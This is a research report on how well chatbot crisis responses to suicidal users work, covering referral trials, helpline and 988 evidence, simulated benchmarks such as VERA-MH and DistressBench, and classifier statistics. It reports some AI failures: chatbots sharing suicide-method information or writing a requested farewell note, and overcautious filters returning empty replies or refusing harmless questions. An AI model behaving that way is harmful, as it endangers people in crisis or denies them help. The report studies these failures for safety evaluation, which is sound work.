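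Dropout adds more uncertainty. The last row of this table assumes that nobody who dropped out used a service or clicked the link.

| | Koko: message | Koko: comparison | Dutch: message | Dutch: comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People in the comparison | 775 | 805 | 610 | 612 |
| Answered or finished | 325 | 327 | 369 | 403 |
| Used a service or link, among those people | 48.9% | 39.8% | 33.1% | 35.7% |
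| The same, counting everyone else as non-users | 20.5% | 16.1% | 20.0% | 23.5% |

Koko's result depends heavily on how many of the people who never replied had tried a service. If 40% of those in the comparison group had, but only 33% of those in the message group, the two groups would have had the same overall rate. Jaroszewski and colleagues got nearly identical results when they used statistical methods to fill in the missing answers, but those methods assume that people who didn't reply tried services at the same rate as similar people who did. Users at high risk were slightly less likely to reply.

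In the Dutch trial, 40% of the message group left before the end, compared with 34% of the comparison group. Some may have found the tailored text too long, and others may have closed the page to call the helpline. In the second case, the trial would have missed people whom the message had persuaded.

Both groups in each trial had access to a basic referral, so the trials tested only whether extra text makes a referral work better. A chatbot company that wants to know whether its banner leads anyone to call would need to compare it with a different response, such as the same reply without a banner.

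### Social media and search advertising

Koko also worked with researchers at Stony Brook University on a randomised trial on social media, where platforms often automatically show hotline numbers to people who search for or post about suicide. The trial, reported in *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023), tested a single-session intervention, a programme completed in one sitting. Social media is more like a general-purpose chatbot than a mental health app is, because many people who receive a crisis response there came for something else.

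A search advertisement reaches people even earlier. In the first of two studies in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023), an advertisement for the US suicide hotline appeared 16,505 times over 16 days to people searching for suicide-related terms. They clicked on it 664 times, which led to 101 calls, or one for every 163 times it appeared. The study had no comparison group, so some of these people might have called anyway. Google often shows a hotline banner for such searches, and the researchers did not know when it had appeared.

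The second study, in Australia, randomised people only after they had clicked. The 6,227 clicks led either to a general support page or to one tailored to the person's age group. The researchers counted 23% of the clicks as leading to engagement. Among people who had searched for terms that did not mention suicide, such as "feeling so alone", engagement was lower with the tailored pages (20%) than with the general one (24%). There was no significant difference among people whose searches were more explicit.

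Engagement in that study included clicking to call a support service, downloading a file or staying on the site for more than two minutes. Someone who left the page open and walked away could count the same as someone who called. The journal also warned readers that the researchers had registered the trial only afterwards, which makes it possible to change the outcome measures once the results are known.

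Onie and colleagues also cite reports that search banners raised hotline calls by 10% in some cases. This bears more directly on whether banners work at all, but the figure comes from a 2010 news report, not a randomised trial.

### From chatbots to helplines

Chatbots rarely ask people why they don't want to call. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Every conversation included a referral to outside help, which the simulated user then refused up to ten times. On average, some chatbots stopped recommending help almost at once, while others continued through nearly all ten refusals. Of the 8,818 replies that still urged the user to seek help after a refusal, only 173 (2%) asked what was stopping them. The Dutch result suggests that answering people's objections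 may not be enough to make them call, but asking about those objections could still help. Nobody has tested which approach leads more real users to make contact.

Some people reach helplines through chatbots. Better Internet for Kids' *Latest helpline trends quarter 4 2025* reports that many callers to European online-safety helplines said an AI tool, particularly ChatGPT, had pointed them there. These helplines deal mostly with problems such as cyberbullying and fraud, so the callers were not necessarily suicidal. South First's *Youngsters turn to AI for mental health* (2026) reports that people increasingly call TeleMANAS, India's national mental health line, after talking to a chatbot, and that in some cases the chatbot had directed them to the line.

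Neither source counts these callers. A count would also have to be compared with the number of referrals, because a thousand calls a week would be a large response to 10,000 referrals but a tiny one to a million. And some of the callers would have found a helpline without the chatbot.

Better data may be coming. Child Helpline International's *Guidelines on Children's Use of AI for Seeking Help and Emotional Support* (2026) advise helplines to ask children, when appropriate, whether they have discussed their problem with an AI, and to record which platform they used. ChatGPT now shows local helplines that users can message with one click, according to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, so the company should be able to count how many people at least open a conversation. That number could be large. In a survey of American adults under 50 reported in Scientific American's *Young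 adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, far more people named generative AI as a possible source of support than named 988, the national crisis line.

### What callers say afterwards

The benefit of a small increase in contacts depends on how much contact helps. Suppose, as in the first section, that contacting a helpline lowers someone's risk of an attempt over the next three months from 2% to 1.5%. Preventing one attempt would then take 200 extra contacts. By the more cautious count of Koko's results, one extra person used a crisis service for every 23 who received the message, so about 4,600 flagged users would have to receive it to prevent one attempt. If contact lowered the risk by twice as much, the number would be about 2,300.

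Researchers don't know what effect contacting a crisis line has, because most studies compare how callers are at the end of a conversation with how they were at the start. Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, reviewed nine studies of telephone lines and seven of text-based services. Conversations with counsellors were generally associated with less distress or suicidal thinking. None of the 16 studies appears to have compared people who reached a counsellor with similar people who did not.

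People tend to call when they feel close to their worst, so many would feel somewhat better an hour later even without calling. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* (Janssen, Van Raak and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study in which callers' suicidal urgency fell during 16% of calls, stayed the same in 76% and rose in 8%. A call may still have helped someone whose urgency stayed the same, if it would otherwise have risen.

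Studies can also define a good outcome generously. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of calls to the line for American military veterans in which 84% ended favourably, meaning that the call resolved the problem or ended in a referral to a local healthcare provider. A chatbot can therefore refer someone to a helpline that then refers them elsewhere. In one of the studies that Spahn and colleagues reviewed, only 44% of callers who received a referral went on to use mental health care.

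For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (2025), Gould, Lake and colleagues interviewed 437 adults who had been suicidal when they called one of 12 American crisis centres in 2020 and 2021. They interviewed them an average of 13 days after the call. Nearly 98% said the call had helped them, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves.

The second figure can't be literally true, because it would mean that hundreds of the 437 would have died without the call. By Gunnell and Frankel's figure, about 1% of people die by suicide in the year after they harm themselves, which would be about four deaths in a group this size. The callers were asked to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Their answers are good evidence that they valued the call, but weak evidence of how many deaths it prevented.

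The sample also leaves out some of the people most likely to have done badly. Counsellors did not invite callers who needed emergency services, interviewers could not reach 141 of those they tried to contact, and anyone who died after the call could not take part. In an earlier study that Gould and colleagues describe, 43% of callers had suicidal thoughts again in the weeks after the call. Hopelessness and psychological pain kept falling during those weeks, but intent to die did not. Without a comparison group, these results can't show whether the call made suicidal thoughts less likely to return.

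### Randomising the counsellors' training

One large study of the American network did use random assignment. *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training* (Gould, Cross and colleagues, 2013) evaluated a course that teaches counsellors how to help suicidal callers. Crisis centres received the training at different times, in random order, so centres still waiting served as the comparison. Observers listened to 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people to 17 centres in 2008 and 2009.

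Callers were significantly more likely to end the call feeling more hopeful and less suicidal, depressed or overwhelmed if their counsellor had ASIST training. These improvements were associated with things counsellors did, such as exploring callers' reasons for living and the friends or relatives who could support them. But according to SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors*, trained counsellors were no more likely than others to ask about past attempts or current plans, and counsellors in both groups often failed to assess the caller's risk.

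Because the order was random, this is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison that what the counsellor does affects how callers feel when they hang up. But every caller in the study spoke to someone, so we can't tell from the result how a typical call compares with no call. Trained counsellors could do better than untrained ones because good calls help, because poor calls do harm, or both. The observers also stopped rating when the call ended.

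No study appears to have randomly assigned some suicidal people to reach a crisis line and others not to, and then counted attempts or deaths. Withholding a helpline from someone who is trying to call would be hard to defend. The closest randomised evidence on deaths comes from the World Health Organization programme described earlier, in which far fewer people died by suicide than in the comparison groups. But that programme contacted people repeatedly, whereas people usually have to call a helpline themselves.

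### The 988 line and suicide deaths

In July 2022, the United States replaced its ten-digit crisis line number with 988 and greatly expanded funding for the centres that answer it. In April 2026, Vishal Patel, Michael Liu and Anupam Jena published the first prominent national analysis of suicide deaths after the change. According to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026), they fitted a statistical model to monthly deaths from 1999 until the launch, and used it to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide had earlier trends continued. The model projected 39,901 deaths from July 2022 to December 2024. The actual number was 35,529, which is 4,372 (11%) fewer.

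Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) describes the difference between projected and actual suicides as 4,372 "lives saved". This is correct only if the projection was right and 988 accounts for the whole difference. The confidence interval around the projection (38,924 to 40,878) covers random variation, but not the possibility that suicides would have fallen for other reasons.

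Patel and colleagues found that suicides among people over 65, who use 988 less, were only 4.5% below projection. There was no similar fall among young people in England, which had no comparable change to its crisis lines. The researchers also checked cancer deaths, which did not change significantly. This makes a general problem with the death records or the model less likely, but it doesn't rule out most other explanations for a fall in suicides, such as better access to mental health care, because those would not affect cancer deaths.

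The comparison between states is the most informative check. In the ten states where answered calls rose most, by 146%, young people's suicides were 18.2% below projection. In the ten where calls rose least, by 24%, they were 10.6% below. A straight line through these two points implies that suicides would still have been about 9% below projection in a state with no increase in calls. On that rough estimate, the growth in calls explains only a small part of the national decline. Two points are weak evidence, however, and 988 could also have helped in ways that call growth doesn't capture, such as through publicity encouraging people to talk to someone they knew.

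Even the extra fall in the high-growth states may have other causes. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher at Syracuse University who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that states with more 988 use may also be investing more in suicide prevention generally. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this and say their study can't establish cause. In Shastri (2026), *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, Jill Harkavy-Friedman of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention welcomed the findings but wanted other researchers to replicate them.

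The size of the fall is also hard to explain by calls alone. The crisis line existed before 2022, so only the additional contacts could have produced a new effect. Even if contact halved a person's risk of dying by suicide, which would be a very large effect, an 11% fall would require that 22% of the young people who would otherwise have died made contact because of the change. Gunnell and Frankel's older British figure for contact with the Samaritans was only 4 to 7%. Young Americans may use 988 much more than that, but the comparison makes it likely that other causes contributed to the fall.

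A stronger test may come from differences in how states fund 988. *Design considerations for developing measures of policy implementation* describes a planned study of states that introduce a phone bill fee for the line. Researchers will compare those states with others on changes in suicide deaths, self-reported attempts from a national survey, and emergency department visits for self-harm and mental health crises. This could show whether steadier funding leads to fewer attempts as well as fewer deaths. Ueda-Ballmer's objection would still apply if the states that adopt a fee also do more to prevent suicide in other ways.

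## Scoring chatbot replies in simulated conversations

Studies of deaths take years, but developers release new models several times a year. To judge a crisis response more quickly, developers and outside researchers score what a chatbot writes to simulated users.

One such test is VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), from the American mental health company Spring Health. Its code, simulated conversations and clinicians' ratings are public. In the version that Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked against clinicians' judgments, the test had four steps:

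1. Clinicians wrote ten profiles of adult users, each with a level of suicide risk and a tendency to disclose it openly or vaguely. The developers also drew on clinicians' advice and treatment guidelines to write a rubric, a set of rules for scoring the chatbot.
2. A language model played each user.
3. The chatbot under test replied over several turns, up to a limit of 20 turns or 4,000 words. It always had the last word, so that it could respond to a late disclosure.
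4. Clinicians or a model judge (a language model that applies the rubric) read the transcript and rated the chatbot on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Best practice | High potential for harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detects potential risk | Picks up statements that suggest suicide risk | Ignores them |
| Confirms risk | Asks directly about safety or suicidal thoughts | Never asks, or asks in a way that invites a "no" |
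| Guides to human care | Gives specific crisis resources and discusses reluctance to seek help | Gives no crisis resources when the user needs them |
| Supportive conversation | Validates the user's experience without reinforcing suicidal thinking | Blames, shames or minimises |
| Follows AI boundaries | Reminds the user of AI's limitations | Encourages the user to rely on AI instead of people |

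A middle rating covers replies that are poor but unlikely to do direct harm, such as repetitive ones. The worst fault in a conversation determines the rating on each dimension, however well the chatbot did otherwise.

### Agreement between clinicians and model judges

Bentley and colleagues simulated 90 conversations. Three different models played each of the ten users in conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six Spring Health clinicians took part, and three of them rated each conversation. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

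α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Pairs of clinicians gave different ratings in 17% of comparisons. If they had assigned the same mix of ratings at random, they would have differed in about 72%. That gives an alpha of 0.77, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the clinicians' majority rating with an alpha of 0.81. This doesn't show that GPT-4o is a better judge than the clinicians, because a majority vote removes many individual errors. When the researchers added GPT-4o to the clinicians as another rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as without it.

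The model judges were less reliable on the most serious failures. The four that Bentley and colleagues tried caught 77% to 85% of the cases that a majority of the clinicians had rated as having high potential for harm. Rerunning a judge would not catch many of the rest, because each judge gave nearly the same ratings every time (alphas of 0.92 to 0.98).

### From easy tests to harder ones

Early tests were simpler. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) reported that two of three leading models came close to or surpassed mental health professionals at judging replies to suicidal people. The researchers did not test the models' own replies. That same year, McBain and colleagues published a test of whether chatbots answered riskier questions less directly, using 30 questions about suicide. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a new version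 of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%.

Some older tests no longer show differences between current models. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated four published tests on six general-purpose models and Ash, a chatbot built for mental health. All seven systems scored close to 100% on two of the tests.

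A harder test appeared in October 2026. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, scored 25 models on 718 conversations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages in advance, so no model plays the user. Each conversation has its own rubric of yes-or-no criteria, about ten on average, and a clinician gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 20. Three model judges vote on whether the reply meets it. The score is:

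score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric has five criteria worth 60 points in total: recognising the distress (12), naming a crisis line (18), offering a calming step (10), stating that the chatbot isn't a clinician (5) and avoiding harmful content (15). A reply that meets every criterion except the calming step scores 50, or 83%. A reply that meets every criterion except the crisis line and the disclaimer scores 37, or 62%.

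The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. The clinicians' reference replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the rubric. The median model met every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations. The table shows the results by dimension and how often pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply met a criterion.

| Dimension | Median model | Best model | Clinicians' agreement |
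| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States that it isn't a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% | 92.8% |
| Helps reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% | 80.9% |
| Gives suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% | 89.5% |
| Recognises the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% | 75.1% |
| Shows compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% | 79.7% |
| Avoids harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% | 84.4% |
| Avoids moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% | 85.9% |

Models were better at avoiding harm than at offering practical help. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it failed to take at least one resource-related action the clinician had asked for.

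That figure overstates the problem. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The 5.5% that offered no route would be about 2% of all the conversations where models recognised the crisis. Most of the replies that fell short gave incomplete or generic advice. In some cases the chatbot had suggested a route earlier but did not repeat it in its final reply, the only one the judges scored.

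Rein and colleagues also found that Claude Fable 5 returned no text in up to 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a content filter. The filter blocked 34.2% of attempts in which the user's distress was escalating, but only 0.8% of those about suicide planning. A test that treats refusal as the safe response would have counted all of these empty replies as successes.

In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce published a larger evaluation, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 versions of models released since May 2024. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support more often than older ones did.

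The remaining problems often arose when a user presented the subject as a practical task, such as writing a story that seemed to be about their own suicide. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reported that a single reply increasingly combined helpful and harmful behaviour. For example, a model might urge the user to seek support and then supply the farewell note they had asked for. A score that counts only referrals would miss the harmful part. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) described similar results from the company Mpathic, which found that leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

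Researchers usually test models through a developer interface, which leaves out parts of the crisis response that users see, such as banners. Transluce had access that let it compare this interface with the consumer apps, and found that, apart from the banners, models were not generally safer in the apps.

### When the user refuses help

Chatbots with similar scores for the first reply can also differ greatly later in a conversation. In Nepal and colleagues' study of simulated users who refused outside help, all 17 chatbots looked nearly identical at the start, recommending help in the first reply in 99.7% of conversations and almost always naming a specific service.

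After the user began refusing help, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped recommending it soonest, persisting through an average of 0.01 refusals out of a possible ten, while Gemini 3.7 Flash persisted longest, through an average of 9.94. For all five chatbots available in two versions, the newer version persisted through fewer refusals. Chatbots kept recommending help through only about 1.3 more refusals when the user had expressed intent to act than when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead.

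Persistence isn't necessarily better, though. After a refusal, the Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked about safety. It would rank above Claude on a rubric that rewarded repeated referrals, but could rank below it on one that rewarded questions about safety. Nepal and colleagues say that the right level of persistence is still unknown. Their simulation can't help determine it, because the scripted user refuses in the same words however well the chatbot responds.

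### What clinicians consider a good reply

Clinicians who agree on how replies score against a rubric may still disagree on which reply is best. During DistressBench's calibration, three clinicians judged whether replies met each criterion, and their agreement was 0.64 on kappa, a measure that works much like alpha. When the same clinicians said whether they would send each of 492 replies, their agreement was about 0.05, barely better than chance.

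The instructions may partly explain the disagreement, since the question about sending a reply was much less specific than a rubric criterion. Even so, clinicians can agree that a reply contains a crisis line and still disagree about whether the reply is the right thing to say.

The scores were only weakly related to these overall judgments. Replies that a clinician would send met 66.5% of the criteria by that clinician's own count, compared with 58.2% for the others. If we picked one reply of each kind at random, the one the clinician would send would have the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

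Some disagreement comes from unclear criteria. Clinicians agreed least on whether a reply had recognised the user's distress. Rein and colleagues think this is because some raters expected the chatbot to name the distress, while others accepted a reply that acted on it without naming it. A clearer instruction would raise agreement, but it wouldn't show which kind of reply helps people more.

VERA-MH's clinicians and DistressBench's both gave matching answers in about 83% of comparisons, but after correction for chance, agreement was higher among VERA-MH's (0.77 versus 0.64). When two of VERA-MH's clinicians disagreed, most commonly one chose the best rating and the other the worst. These clinicians worked for the same company, trained together on the rubric and received feedback during the study, so clinicians with different training might disagree more.

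The models' preferences also differed from the rubric. Rein and colleagues showed each of 22 models one of its own replies that had failed a criterion, next to a reply that met it. For 85% of the rubric weight they had lost, the models could identify the reply that met the criterion when told what it was, but had not judged that reply better. Sometimes they argued that leaving out a resource had been right. They may have been defending poor replies, but the rubric could also be wrong in some cases, and only evidence about users could show which.

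### Long replies and visible caution

A reply can score higher for displaying caution whether or not that helps the user. In the example with five criteria, adding a sentence saying that the chatbot isn't a clinician would raise the shorter reply's score from 62% to 70%. Most DistressBench rubrics include a criterion for this kind of statement because the model that drafted them had to cover a fixed list of dimensions. The clinicians who edited the drafts could remove the criterion, but they kept it in 669 of the 718 conversations.

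Among replies to the same conversation, longer ones also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.43). Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. This adjustment may be too harsh, because naming a crisis line or setting out a safety plan takes words. But the model judges score the whole reply, and someone in acute distress may not read all 747 words. VERA-MH partly addresses this by marking a chatbot down for presenting resources in an overwhelming way.

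Caution also affects how we read the 30-question test. Ash never directly answered the questions that clinicians rated as high risk, while GPT-5.1 did so 79% of the time. This makes Ash look safer, but it also directly answered only 5% of the very low-risk questions, which the GPT-5 models always answered. A mental health app may have good reasons to ask why someone wants to know, but a user with a harmless question could find this frustrating and stop using it.

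Making a chatbot less cautious doesn't reliably improve its replies either. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models real social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. When told what the posts contained, the models engaged more, but a model judge did not consistently rate their replies as less risky. Instructions written with clinicians reduced both refusals and risk scores. The risk scores may have fallen partly because the instructions and the scoring rubric both call for attention to the person's distress.

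### Simulated users and real ones

A good score is useful only if the chatbot behaves similarly with real people. Spring Health's clinicians gave VERA-MH's simulated users an average of 3.4 out of 5 for realistic symptoms and circumstances, and 2.9 for realistic communication. They thought the users repeated themselves too much, which the developers have since tried to fix. The clinicians' ratings of how openly a user disclosed risk matched that user's profile only 37% of the time. Vague disclosures are the hardest to detect, and the test may contain fewer of them than its designers think.

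Simulated users may also be too alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared answers from 17 models playing patients with answers from real people who had the same total scores on psychiatric questionnaires. The models' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. At fairly high total scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of cases, compared with around half of real people with the same totals.

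In one comparison, students told to fake an injury for money gave answers much closer to those of injured students than any model did, so pretending alone doesn't explain the models' answers.

A chatbot tested on such users rarely meets someone who sleeps well and goes to work but is thinking about suicide. The lack of variety can also change test results. When an AI system interviewed simulated patients to assess their depression, it placed about a quarter of them at the intended severity, compared with about half when the researchers based the patients on real people's symptoms. These results come from questionnaires and clinical interviews, so the problem could be larger or smaller in crisis conversations.

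Clinicians who judge the plausibility of each transcript may not notice that the whole set covers too few kinds of people. *SimAI* (2026) describes a simulator that models how a patient's thoughts, emotions and behaviour affect one another. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees rated its patients as more authentic than those from other simulators. It would still be worth checking whether its patients vary as much as real ones do.

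Transluce instead used anonymised patterns from real chats to make its simulated users more realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic provided the patterns but not the conversations themselves.

DistressBench avoids some of these problems because people wrote its messages, but the user's next message is the same whether the chatbot asks a good question or a bad one. Nearly all of DistressBench's multi-turn conversations have only three user messages, so they can't show what happens in a long exchange.

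Stamatis and colleagues also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash. Some users expressed risk in ways a test designer would be unlikely to invent. One had set up a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and levels of danger, and Ash's separate safety classifier did not respond when the user later wrote only in that code.

A model judge flagged 800 of the conversations for possible suicidal ideation or self-injury. Ash's classifier had already detected 456 of these, and clinicians reviewed the other 344. They confirmed risk in 80, and Ash had provided crisis resources in 77 of those. All three failures involved self-injury without suicidal intent. Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, which is three out of 800, but the 800 include 264 conversations in which clinicians found no risk. Excluding those, the rate is about 0.56%, assuming the classifier's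 456 detections were all correct.

The model judge could have missed other cases, so clinicians also reviewed 600 conversations chosen at random. They found risk in six, and Ash had provided resources in all six. The researchers used the rule of three to conclude that failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations involved risk, so a 0.5% failure rate could still mean that Ash failed in half of the conversations involving risk. Six successes out of six are consistent with a true success rate as low as 54%.

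In one simulated test, Ash gave harmful replies to 0.4% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, or 10% when the prompt added that the request was for a presentation. The audit doesn't show how well such tests predict real behaviour, because it counted whether real users received crisis resources, not how often they received harmful replies. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker. People who choose a mental health app may also write differently from people who use a general-purpose chatbot.

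### What a score can support

No published study appears to show that users do better with chatbots that score higher on any of these tests. Bentley and colleagues say they don't know whether VERA-MH's results carry over to users' outcomes, and Rein and colleagues don't claim that DistressBench scores are related to real-world harm. Even Stamatis and colleagues' audit went no further than checking whether Ash delivered the resources. So none of these scores has been validated as a substitute measure.

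We can't yet tell from a rise in score from 71% to 88% how many suicide attempts a model would prevent, or whether it would prevent any. The model could have gained the extra points by adding a calming step that helps someone through a dangerous hour, or by adding a disclaimer that has no effect.

The case for simulated tests is much stronger when they reveal plainly dangerous behaviour. Two of VERA-MH's 90 conversations failed because, according to the model judge, the chatbot had shared information about suicide methods. A developer doesn't need a trial to decide to fix that, and it would be wrong to wait until real users receive such replies. Transluce points out that simulation can find these risks without exposing anyone in crisis to them. Researchers can also test an old and a new model with the same simulated user to spot new faults before release.

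Passing a test provides weaker reassurance. Transluce's 50,000 conversations averaged about 650 for each model version. If none of 650 conversations contained a dangerous reply, the true rate could still be as high as 0.46%. According to Bentley and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 figures implied that roughly 1.2 million people a week indicated a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT. At a rate of 0.46%, about 5,500 of them would receive a dangerous reply each week, even if the simulated users were a perfect sample of the real ones.

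## Finding crisis conversations and linking them to outcomes

To learn whether a crisis response prevents harm, researchers need to know which users showed signs of risk, how the chatbot responded, and who later attempted suicide or died. Chatbot companies hold the first two kinds of information, while hospitals, insurers and death registers hold most of the third. Both sets of records have errors and gaps, and matching them adds more.

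### How often a flag is right

Jaroszewski and colleagues tested Koko's classifiers on about 10,000 posts that trained coders had labelled as a crisis or not. The classifiers caught 64% of the crisis posts (sensitivity) and correctly left 98% of the other posts unflagged (specificity). Of the posts they flagged, 90% were crises (positive predictive value).

The 90% holds only for a sample like that one. The three figures fit together only if roughly a fifth of the labelled posts were crises. For any other base rate:

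positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

| Base rate | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 89% |
| 5% | 63% |
| 1% | 24% |
| 0.15% | 4.6% |

The last row uses OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among one million users, classifiers this accurate would correctly flag 960 people, miss 540 and wrongly flag about 20,000. Koko sent uncertain posts to three moderators. That would be hard to do for a billion users, because having three people check every flag, at an assumed one minute each, would take about 26,000 full-time reviewers.

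Even the 4.6% positive predictive value is uncertain, because a specificity reported as 98% could be anything from 97.5% to 98.5% before rounding. That range alone means the positive predictive value could be anywhere from 3.7% to 6.0%.

Koko's trial also suggests that the 90% was too high in practice. Koko flagged 5.4% of the users who posted. If the classifiers were as accurate in the trial as on the labelled posts, about 35% of the flags would have been false, whereas Jaroszewski and colleagues expected 9.5%. Of the flagged users, 34.5% did not acknowledge being in crisis. About half of these said that Koko had misread them, and the rest said they had been writing about someone else. The close match may be a coincidence, since moderators corrected some flags and some users may have hidden a crisis.

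Accuracy also depends on whether the classifier labels messages, conversations or people. If it wrongly flags 2% of ordinary messages and its errors are independent, someone who sends 50 ordinary messages a week has a 64% chance of at least one false flag. Real errors tend to cluster in the same users, such as novelists, so fewer people would be affected. But a company still can't assume that specificity measured on single posts will hold for a week of someone's conversations.

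### Estimating what the classifier missed

Reviewers can find false alarms by reading conversations that the classifier flagged. To find missed cases, they have to read some that it did not flag. If they read a random sample of these, they can estimate the number of missed cases by multiplying the share of crises in the sample by the total number of unflagged conversations.

In the example above, the roughly 979,000 unflagged users include 540 missed cases. Reviewers who read the conversations of 10,000 of these users would expect to find five or six. If they found six, they would estimate about 590 missed cases and a sensitivity of 62%. Because six is a small number, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity would be wide, from about 43% to 82%.

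Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly labelled one in 1,000 ordinary users as being in crisis, they would add about ten false cases to the five or six real ones. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent case without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

Reading more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold makes the estimate more precise. Suppose 400 of the 540 missed cases are among the 20,000 users with the highest unflagged scores. If reviewers read 2,000 of those and 8,000 of the rest, and weight each group by its size, the standard error falls from about 230 missed cases to about 140. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from low-scoring conversations, so the company still needs to sample those. The Ash user who wrote about self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours, for example, might have scored far below the threshold.

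### Rates that change when users do not

A company that publishes the share of users it flags may seem to be reporting how many are at risk. But that share also includes false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

With Koko's accuracy and a base rate of 0.15%, a company would flag 2.09% of users. If the number of users at risk doubled, the flagged share would rise only to 2.19%. If engineers improved the specificity to 98.5% and nothing else changed, the flagged share would fall to 1.59%. A reader could easily overlook the doubling in risk and mistake the effect of better specificity for a large fall in suicidal thinking.

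The company can rearrange the formula to estimate the true base rate, but only if it knows the specificity very precisely. In this example, the estimate is 0.15% if the company correctly puts the specificity at 98%, 0.31% if it uses 98.1%, and just below zero if it uses 97.9%. OpenAI cautioned that its later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

A new chatbot can also change the rate by asking about suicidal thoughts more often. Counting only what users write before the chatbot's first reply removes much of this effect, although earlier conversations may still influence what they disclose. When the classifier changes, the company can run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a few weeks to measure the difference.

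### What to record

A log for studying crisis responses needs more than a list of flagged conversations.

| Record | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Time of each message and reply | Puts events in order and fixes when follow-up starts |
| Version of the model and of the company's crisis policy | Separates responses that changed between updates |
| Classifier version and score | Lets researchers work out who a different threshold would have flagged |
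| Response assigned to the user | Keeps the comparison fair when the product fails to deliver it |
| What appeared on the screen | Reveals those failures |
| Later clicks and return visits | Shows early reactions |
| Conversations just below the threshold | Helps estimate missed cases |

The log should record both the response each user was assigned and the response they were shown. Suppose a company assigns a new banner to 10,000 flagged users, but a fault on older phones hides it from 1,000 of them. People with older phones may be poorer and at higher risk, so leaving them out of the analysis could make the banner look safer than it is. The main comparison should include all 10,000 users. ChatGPT's log would also need the model version for each reply, because ChatGPT can switch models between messages.

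Return visits are hard to interpret. Someone who never comes back may have recovered, moved to another chatbot or died.

Most of these entries don't require the conversation text, so a company could delete the text early and keep the rest. But it could then no longer recheck its labels when definitions change. Keeping the text of a random sample for longer is a reasonable compromise if users have agreed to it.

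### Users who drop out of the records

Koko did not ask for names or record anyone's age, gender or location. That protected its users, but it also means nobody can find out whether any of the 1,580 people in the trial later attempted suicide. The same problem arises when people use a general-purpose chatbot without an account.

Account deletion can bias results more than anonymity does if one reply leads more users to delete their accounts than another. Suppose two groups of equal size receive different replies, and 30 users in each group later attempt suicide. Of those 30, 10% in the first group and 30% in the second have already deleted their accounts. If deletion removes them from the study, researchers will count 27 attempts in the first group and 21 in the second. The second reply will appear to reduce attempts by 22%, when it only led more users to delete their accounts. To avoid this,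 the company would need to keep a minimal record of which reply each participant received, even after the conversations are deleted.

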